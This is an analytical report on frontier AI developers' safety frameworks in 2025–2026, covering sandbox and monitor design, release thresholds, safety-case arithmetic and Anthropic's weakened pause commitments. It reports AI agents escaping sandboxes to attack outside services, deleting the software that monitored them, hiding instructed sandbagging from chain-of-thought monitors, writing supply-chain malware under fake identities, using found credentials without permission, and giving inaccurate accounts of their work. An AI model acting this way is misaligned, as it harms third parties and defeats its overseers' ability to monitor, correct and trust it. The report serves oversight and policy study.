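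A numerical example shows what makes such an argument difficult. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that agents in a run will try to reach outside systems, a 2% chance that an attempt gets through the sandbox, and a 10% chance that monitoring fails to stop it in time. If the three are independent, the chance of an incident is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

But if the same weakness defeats both the sandbox and the monitor, the last factor drops out and the risk is ten times as high. If the agents most likely to try are also the ones most able to succeed, the risk rises further. OpenAI's experience suggests that such links are common. In July one service gave the agents both a message board and a way out, and in October an agent removed the software that was monitoring it. A good safety case would therefore have to show that the layers of protection fail for different reasons.

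OpenAI's scheme, published on November 18, uses a different mix of protections at each stage. In research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model's alignment. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work and can connect it to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. The model's alignment and the controls built into the surrounding software matter more at this stage and when the model goes to customers. At each stage, OpenAI has to judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

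The scheme fixes much of the weakness of a single gate at release, because a model must now pass a review before employees use it widely. But the reviews take place between stages, so there is none before research begins, and the Hugging Face incident happened during research. Protection at that stage has to come from the safety cases and simulated attacks. OpenAI may also send its judgments to its Safety Advisory Group, but doesn't promise to do so every time.

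### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic set an even earlier gate, before pre-training. It delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for alignment and security work, to which it had reassigned many of its technical staff.

Delaying pre-training postpones the creation of weights that the company has to protect. It also gives staff time to repair the training tasks and sandboxes that the model will use later in reinforcement learning. The delay doesn't directly prevent another break-out, because a model in pre-training mostly processes text and takes no actions.

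In his November essay, Amodei presents the company's recent measures as first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. One of them is a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents left their first unauthorized message on May 12 and reached the internet 14 days later, on May 26. A company that watched closely might have caught the problem in that time, but OpenAI saw the signs in late May and took until July to understand them. The wait is therefore useful only if someone studies the model during it and can extend it.

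### Hardening before a run or after an incident

An incident shows a developer where its defenses are weak. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July but hadn't found the flaws that its agents combined. The attack also made it easier to justify stopping valuable work. But Hugging Face and other companies bore some of the harm, and OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems while hundreds of people waited to use them. It had to stop work again two months later because of a different weakness.

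Hardening before a training run protects outsiders and lets a company plan. It isn't necessarily quicker, since the pauses whose length OpenAI disclosed add up to about 25 days, while Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks. But it is less disruptive, because staff can continue other research and no half-trained model sits idle. Anthropic's delay followed break-outs at both companies and benefited from what was learned from them, so it isn't a pure example of hardening in advance.

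When a developer hardens its defenses in advance, it must test them with models weaker than the one they will have to contain. If capability doubles every four months and a training run lasts three, the model at the end is about 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 times as capable as the best model at the start. OpenAI recommends attacking the sandboxes with intermediate versions of the new model, which reduces this problem. The developer must then be willing to stop an expensive run partway through if an attack succeeds.

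### What would justify a restart

OpenAI has explained what it did during its pauses, but hasn't said exactly what result would have made it extend them. Before the October restart, it said its agents had found no route they could "easily" exploit while concealing it. There could still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or that its monitors would notice but its staff might again be slow to close. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* makes a similar complaint about the offline policy, which will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", because OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

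When a company stops, it could do better by setting the conditions for restarting then. For the sandbox, it could have two teams search for flaws separately and compare their results. If one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because hard-to-find flaws escape both teams, but even a rough estimate is more informative than a list of repairs. If the teams keep finding entirely different flaws, the company isn't ready to restart.

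To test its monitor, the company could plant unauthorized actions of kinds the monitor's designers have never seen. If the monitor catches all 300 planted actions, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar actions. Unannounced drills would show how long people take to stop a run, which was the weak point in both June and September.

Evidence about the models' own behavior is harder to get. Before its largest run, OpenAI trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved, but a larger run may produce different behavior. Detected cheating might fall only because a model hides it better, so researchers would have to search past transcripts by several methods, including ones the model never encountered in training, before concluding that the model cheats less.

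Someone outside each company should also check the results, since OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves when to resume. Before its next large run, OpenAI could invite METR and Redwood back to test whether it has fixed the weaknesses they found in the summer, and let them publish their conclusions.

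## Were safeguards ready in time? The threshold crossings of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several models that had reached a dangerous level of ability, or for which the companies could not rule this out. According to the companies, nearly all of these models already had the protections that company policy required when they were released.

| Model | Level, and when the developer recognized it | Safeguards already in place | Safeguards added | Time from recognition to release |
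|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 as a precaution, May 22, 2025 | ASL-2 protections, and a plan for ASL-3 from October 2024 | Filters for weapons questions, over 100 security controls | Same day |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology, July 2025 | Preparations announced in June | Stronger misuse safeguards and security for biology | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Protections for High in biology | OpenAI's first protections for High in cybersecurity | Same day |
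| Claude Mythos Preview | No formal cyber threshold; too dangerous for general release, April 7, 2026 | ASL-3 protections | Access for vetted organizations only | Same day, but no general release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No formal cyber threshold, June 2026 | ASL-3 protections, vetted access | Cyber safeguards on Fable, the public model | About two months after Mythos Preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity: not ruled out on August 7, 2026, confirmed on September 1 | GPT-5.6's filters, monitoring of many training runs | Encrypted weights, stricter isolation, monitoring of all agents, stronger refusals | 27 days, or 2 from confirmation |
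| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High in cybersecurity and biology, September 22, 2026 | The safeguards of GPT-5.6 | No new set | Same day |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated research, November 10, 2026, declared for the company but not for the model | Restricted computing clusters, central monitoring under way | Delay of the next model's pre-training | Already released |

The developers choose both when to recognize a dangerous ability and when to release the model, so these intervals probably make them look better prepared than they were. A company that assesses a model just before launch will record a delay of zero days, however long the model has had the ability. A more useful measure would be how long each model had the ability before its protections took effect. OpenAI, for example, was already training and testing Astra before August 7, when it announced that it was adding encryption for the weights.

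There are also few cases. A process that fails 35% of the time would produce seven successes out of seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7), so the seven launches before Mythos 5.2 would be weak evidence of reliability even if all had gone perfectly. The record would also omit any crossing that no developer noticed. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the July models suggests that this could happen.

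Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Outside testers contributed some, but they had little time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. There is also little evidence about other companies. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted access at first, but the restriction alone doesn't show that the model has reached one of Google's critical levels.

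### Biology in 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. This was a precaution, as Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

Anthropic had published its detailed plan for ASL-3 seven months earlier, making this the best example so far of a developer preparing early for a particular threshold. It also gives a rough lower limit for lead time, since going from a detailed plan to working protections took at least seven months. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch, so the standard it met on time was lower than the one in force two weeks before launch.

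OpenAI also had a warning from its tests of deep research in early 2025. It later said that in June it had set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. In July, about five months after the warning, it gave its first High classification in biology to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer.

Both companies probably also had more time than their tests indicated. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that written biology tests overstate how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. If so, the protections were in place before the danger they were meant to address.

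### Cybersecurity from February to June 2026

The companies had less time to spare in cybersecurity, because a model that can demonstrate a working attack in a test can use the same skill outside it. The first model OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized programming model, in February 2026. A month later, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI extended the approach to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model.

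By April, two models were well ahead of GPT-5.4. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with filters, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to the vetted members of Project Glasswing. Their models were roughly equal in ability, but the companies disagreed about whether cyber safeguards were good enough for a general release.

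Later evidence gives Anthropic's view a little support. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with prompts designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, the model refused only 57% of them. But OpenAI ran this test without its production filters, and attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier models. The result shows that GPT-5.5 depended heavily on its filters, but the test didn't measure how well those filters worked.

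In June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users. Anthropic's own framework had allowed Fable's release, but the US government then suspended all access to both models with its export control directive. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the suspension is poor evidence about whether Fable's safeguards worked.

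### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

On the night of August 6, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It said so publicly the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* says the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

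OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and restricted the networks and tools the model could reach. It also began monitoring Astra's chain of thought wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it on September 3.

OpenAI finished its safeguards in 27 days, far less than the 6 to 12 months a full set might take, because much of the work was already done. It had filters from GPT-5.6 and had been monitoring many of its training runs. It had also begun repairing its research systems 18 days before the 27-day period, on July 20, when it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A company starting from nothing would need far longer.

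OpenAI could have started work on the safeguards for Critical models sooner. It had classified its first model as High in cybersecurity almost seven months before it designated Astra as Critical, but its framework still did not specify those safeguards. OpenAI worked out many of them only once it had a model that might need them. The safeguards were ready for Astra's release but late for its development, which is when OpenAI's own rules first require them.

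### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first tested Astra on benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled.

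To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found two zero-day flaws during the test and used them in its attacks.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong defenses. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task). They supervised the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

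Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found a previously unknown flaw and used it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside company that tests models for offensive cyber abilities, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

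OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, but a browser and an operating system are only two, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended targets were still out of reach. OpenAI could have used this to justify classifying Astra as High, so it deserves credit for choosing the stricter level. But by then the choice had little downside for the company, which announced the designation together with its judgment that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Choosing the stricter level would be a harder test for a company whose safeguards were still months away.

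### How strong the safeguards were

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and then tested it with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for Sol (53.9 to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so Astra is clearly better at refusing these prompts.

The comparison favors Astra, however, because attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Sol's refusal rate of only 10.3% on the most severe biology prompts therefore doesn't show how it responds to ordinary users. As a partial check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to train Astra.

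Even a refusal rate of 91.5% leaves a determined attacker with a good chance. If someone tries ten different prompts of this kind and the results are independent, the probability that at least one gets past the model is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

For Sol it would be over 99%. These figures describe the model alone, and filters and account checks have to catch what it lets through. OpenAI's automated attackers, which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the testing, found new ways to get help with exploits from the protected system. OpenAI says it added protections against these methods. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

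The safeguards also hinder legitimate work. By default, Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks in which defenders wanted an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% for vetted users of Daybreak.

A second set of safeguards covers harm that Astra might do without any malicious user. A monitor reads its chain of thought and actions and can pause or end a conversation. Axios reports that ChatGPT users may be asked to review a flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API simply stops. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't check each action in advance, so some harm can occur before it intervenes. For one kind of API request, it can raise an alert but can't stop the work automatically, because it can't link related requests.

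Astra also made this kind of monitoring less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. For example, when OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

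OpenAI then told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol almost every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI has not seen Astra do this without instructions, but writes that if it did, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better on most sabotage tasks. Astra also could not hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

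AISI's results suggest why reading the chain of thought may become less useful. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning gives a monitor less to read, so a safeguard that was ready for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if nobody has weakened it. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses beyond a limit, which it doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

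### Two tests of whether Astra stays within bounds

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra attacks systems that are outside its assignment. Their tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest problems in ExploitGym | Difficult hacking challenges after earlier attempts have failed |
| Targets outside the assignment | Two planted services near the task | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
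| Environment | A test environment with planted weaknesses | Other AI models invent what tools and websites return |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Not active | Off |
| Sol | Attacked in 55.4% of runs | Attacked in 6.3% of runs |
| Astra | No attacks | Attacked in 29.2% of runs |

OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face attack. The company hid an extra copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure, where a model could get it only by attacking a service outside its assignment. Astra never attempted such an attack, and it solved the assigned problem without cheating in 1.3% of runs.

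A result of zero is stronger evidence of a low rate when it comes from more runs. In a later repeat of the test, Sol solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of runs, which implies at least about 300 runs. If Astra had the same number of runs and they were independent, its true rate of attack in this test is probably below about 1%.

The result is much weaker evidence about other situations, since the honeypot covers only two services. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, but it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. It expanded its explanation of these limits on September 9, six days after the release.

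AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Models had recently attempted such attacks on real open-source projects, some of them during AISI's own tests, which compared two simulated networks in 122 runs of seven models. The programmer Simon Willison was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. With Astra, AISI simulated the whole internet, so nobody could be harmed.

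In these simulations, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project, created fake identities, and made honest contributions first to gain the developers' trust. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. The system card reports such behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it more explicitly.

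The higher rate, 29.2%, comes from results AISI published on September 28, as The Next Web reported. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says Astra was also more likely to attack than GPT-5.5. The gap between 12% and 29.2% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario or on how AISI counts an attack.

AISI's result refutes any general claim that Astra stays within its assignment, because one kind of failure is enough to do that. OpenAI's zero can't prove such a claim, however many runs it is based on. But AISI's figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack real projects. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows the target is fake, the result is much less worrying. AISI warns against relying on this explanation, because other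 companies' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before attacking them.

A difference in skill may also explain part of the gap between the models. AISI's later figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of them even if it is no more willing to try. The fall from 12% to 0.4% is encouraging because clear instructions are very easy to add, but whoever writes them has to anticipate the actions to forbid.

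Both tests ran with the cyber safeguards off, so neither measures what an Astra customer would see. The results are more relevant to research and testing, where developers often turn the safeguards off.

OpenAI also ran a broader test by replaying 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 serious oversteps by Astra (0.063%) and 73 by Sol (0.135%). In one, Astra found a secret access key while investigating a fault and used it to read internal messages without asking. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks a day would lead to about 630 serious oversteps. Astra did better than Sol, but its rate is still too high to rely on the model's good behavior alone.

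Apollo Research found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because of this and because Apollo had so little time, it doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior in its tests substantial evidence either way.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for leaving the unfavorable outside findings out of its launch announcement, which presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol. OpenAI published those findings in the system card the same day. The criticism is still fair when applied to the headline claim, because most customers read an announcement but not a technical document this long.

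### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

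An improvement in the new model may help explain the problem. It was less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model that keeps looking for ways around obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. AISI's scenario puts a model under this kind of pressure because earlier attempts have already failed.

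This is the clearest case so far of a developer's own tests stopping the release of a nearly finished model. OpenAI withheld the model because of its behavior. A rule based only on capability might have allowed the release, because OpenAI has no level above Critical and already had safeguards for that level. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," but gave no score, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by withholding its first Critical model, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI plans to find out why the behavior got worse while it keeps refining the underlying model.

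### Preparing for Critical in biology

In biology, OpenAI has started preparing for the next level, Critical, before any model has reached it. It is developing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might misuse a Critical model, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out where safeguards would matter most. For Astra, it introduced three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and kept one older test. In each, the model has to predict experimental results, such as which changes to a virus's outer shell will still let the virus assemble.

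Astra was below the indicative threshold for Critical on all four. On three of them, a comparison with Sol shows how quickly the scores are rising:

| Test | Sol | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell assembly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

On the protein test, two more gains of the same size would bring a model to the threshold. METR tested Sol in June, less than three months before Astra's release, so at that pace OpenAI would have about half a year before a model reached it. The other two scores barely moved, and one comparison between two models is a weak basis for a forecast. OpenAI also calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. Even so, half a year is less than the seven months between Anthropic's detailed plan for ASL-3 and the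 activation of ASL-3, and OpenAI is still drawing up its list of possible safeguards.

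## When safeguards are late: promises to stop and the pressure of competition

If a model reaches the Critical capability level in biology before OpenAI has finished its safeguards, the company's own rules require it to halt development. A gate works only if the developer obeys such a rule even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic was the first company to promise to do this, but in 2026 it withdrew the unconditional version of that promise.

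### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level of protections in place in time. Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an exception. In version 1.0, the exception was very narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

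Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. The exception now applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in that case. But the exception was in a footnote, and the company still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Many readers took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

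Anthropic loosened other rules in the same period. According to the changelog in its current policy, version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That reason is fair, but the commitment had also forced the company to work one level ahead.

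Anthropic ended its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the decision as a collective action problem, in which every party would gain if all held back, but a party that holds back alone loses. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

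In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. What it still *promises* depends on its competitors. Version 3.4 sets these conditions:

| If Anthropic has | it will |
|---|---|
| developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
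| "strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop" such a model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
| "strong evidence that a competitor has implemented a risk mitigation" that is significantly better than its own and no more costly to adopt | "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but not necessarily delay |

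"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but not automate research would therefore trigger neither promise to delay.

The table also omits the case of a strong competitor with weaker protections. Zvi considers this the most likely case and presumes Anthropic would then proceed. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. When a developer classifies a model as a precaution, doubt about the model's ability leads to more protection, but doubt about competitors can lead to less, because without clear or strong evidence about them Anthropic has no duty to wait.

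The promise in the first row may already be relevant, since Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't identify those models or give a date in its filing. Even if the first of them is imminent, Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Such evidence is hard to imagine when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's account of Amodei's November essay.

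### Similar clauses at other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

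OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even when a competitor was only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also starts from a high standard and allows exceptions, while Anthropic's present policy starts from a lower standard and raises it when competitors behave well. But staying above a competitor's safeguards is a weak limit if the competitor has almost none. OpenAI could then meet it with very modest safeguards, and only its own judgment about overall risk would require more.

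Open-weight models make this a practical concern. They have trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, and once someone publishes the weights, users can remove most of the safeguards. A company could argue that its filters on an equally capable model no longer prevent much harm. That argument would not apply to a more capable model, which could still add danger.

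Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 thresholds depended on what other tools were available, so the company needed no separate exception. All four companies can therefore do less if others do.

### Why it is hard to wait alone

Developers that would all rather wait can still end up proceeding. Suppose, for example, that two equally advanced developers, A and B, each have a model whose safeguards are late. In the invented numbers below, higher is better and A's result comes first.

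| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both wait. But if B proceeds, A gets 0 by waiting and 2 by proceeding, so A waits only if it trusts B enough. If p is the probability that B waits, A expects 4p from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 from proceeding. Waiting is better when

4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3.

More competitors make this harder. Suppose A has four rivals, each 90% likely to wait, and any one of them can spoil the result by proceeding. The chance that all four wait is 0.9^4 ≈ 66%, which is just too low.

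A credible common rule changes the result by penalizing developers that proceed. If the expected penalty is e, A waits when p > (2 − e)/3. A penalty of 4 with a 25% chance of detection gives e = 1, and A then needs to be only 33% confident that B will wait. If e is above 2, A waits whatever it believes about B. An imperfectly enforced rule can still help a lot, because each developer also knows that the others face the penalty.

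A large lead changes the result in another way. If A would still be ahead after waiting alone, its payoff in that case might be 3 instead of 0, and A should wait whatever B does. B can predict this and also does better by waiting. But if B could overtake A during the pause, and valued that at 5, B would proceed, so A's lead has to be longer than its wait.

American developers' leads over one another are too short for much of this work. Anthropic's work on ASL-3 took at least seven months, more than twice a lead of three months. A lead that short helps a developer whose safeguards are a few weeks late, but not one that has barely started on them.

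Some critics think even America's lead over China is too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, while governments negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have developers resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China.

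The illustration assumes that developers prefer joint restraint. If A and B would each get 5 by proceeding while the other waited, both would proceed however much they trusted each other, and only a penalty could stop them. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation developers are in, because a company that says it can't wait would make the same argument whether it was worried about losing its influence over safety, its revenue or both.

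### The dispute over version 3.0

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic had practical reasons for the change. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, emphasized how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and said that security at RAND's level 5 isn't currently possible. A promise to pause until such security existed could have meant stopping indefinitely.

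Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow.

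Zvi objects that people relied on the old promises when making important decisions. For outsiders, he argues, the main purpose of the safety levels was to constrain Anthropic by making it either take an expensive precaution or admit that it had not. The new policy, under which Anthropic judges its own arguments, doesn't do that. Zvi's most serious complaint is that the policy doesn't require Anthropic to do anything before it releases a model. He also fears that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to do so.

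Williams and Freund share part of this worry. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't have the same effect. They give this loss less weight than Zvi does, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the old promise always had an exception.

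Later events give some support to the case for honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. In November 2026 it declared that it had reached one, on borderline evidence. Zinner reports that METR calculated a rate of progress from the figures in Anthropic's private August report, and that they implied 1.97 times the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. A company facing a compulsory pause would probably have used that doubt to wait for more data.

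This evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for its share sale, where it had legal reasons to disclose such things. The declaration also required little of the company. It would have required much more under the old rule on security against theft by states, Anthropic's most demanding promise, but the company had dropped that rule nine months before the declaration would have brought it into effect.

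One weakness of Anthropic's collective action argument is that any developer can use it. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, each can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps up with the other four, and none will stop. Williams and Freund write that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation than it had by March.

The honesty argument justifies withdrawing a promise that a company doesn't intend to keep, but the company could still make smaller promises that it can keep on its own. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. In November Anthropic adopted one small measure of this kind, the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes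 the wait as experimental. Such a rule is a small burden and easy to check, so it is easier to keep when competition is intense.

### Whether developers keep their frameworks

Independent graders have mostly assessed how good the frameworks are, which is easier than finding out whether companies follow them. Their grades don't show what a company will do when its safeguards are late. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in 2025, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 35%. Four of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had no full framework, so they had made few promises.

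Checking compliance takes inside information, and much of what is public comes from the companies. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and then rewrote several rules to be more flexible.

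OpenAI also disclosed a failure in September 2026, when its staff far exceeded the new time limit for stopping a suspicious run. The companies deserve credit for these admissions, which also show that a developer can break its rules through delay and confusion without deciding to put profit first.

Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but its policy limits the review to procedure. A reviewer could confirm that the company published a risk report on time without judging whether it should have released the model.

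METR went further at Anthropic, reading the private version of the August risk report and disputing part of its conclusion. But Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published, and it redacted heavily. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up.

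That may well be right, but if so, competition also weakens the remedy for competitive pressure. In the illustration, A waits only if it is confident enough that B will too, and A can't gain much confidence from evidence that B has to keep secret. Outside evaluators could help by confirming that a company has stopped a particular training run without revealing how the run works.

### What the delays of 2026 prove

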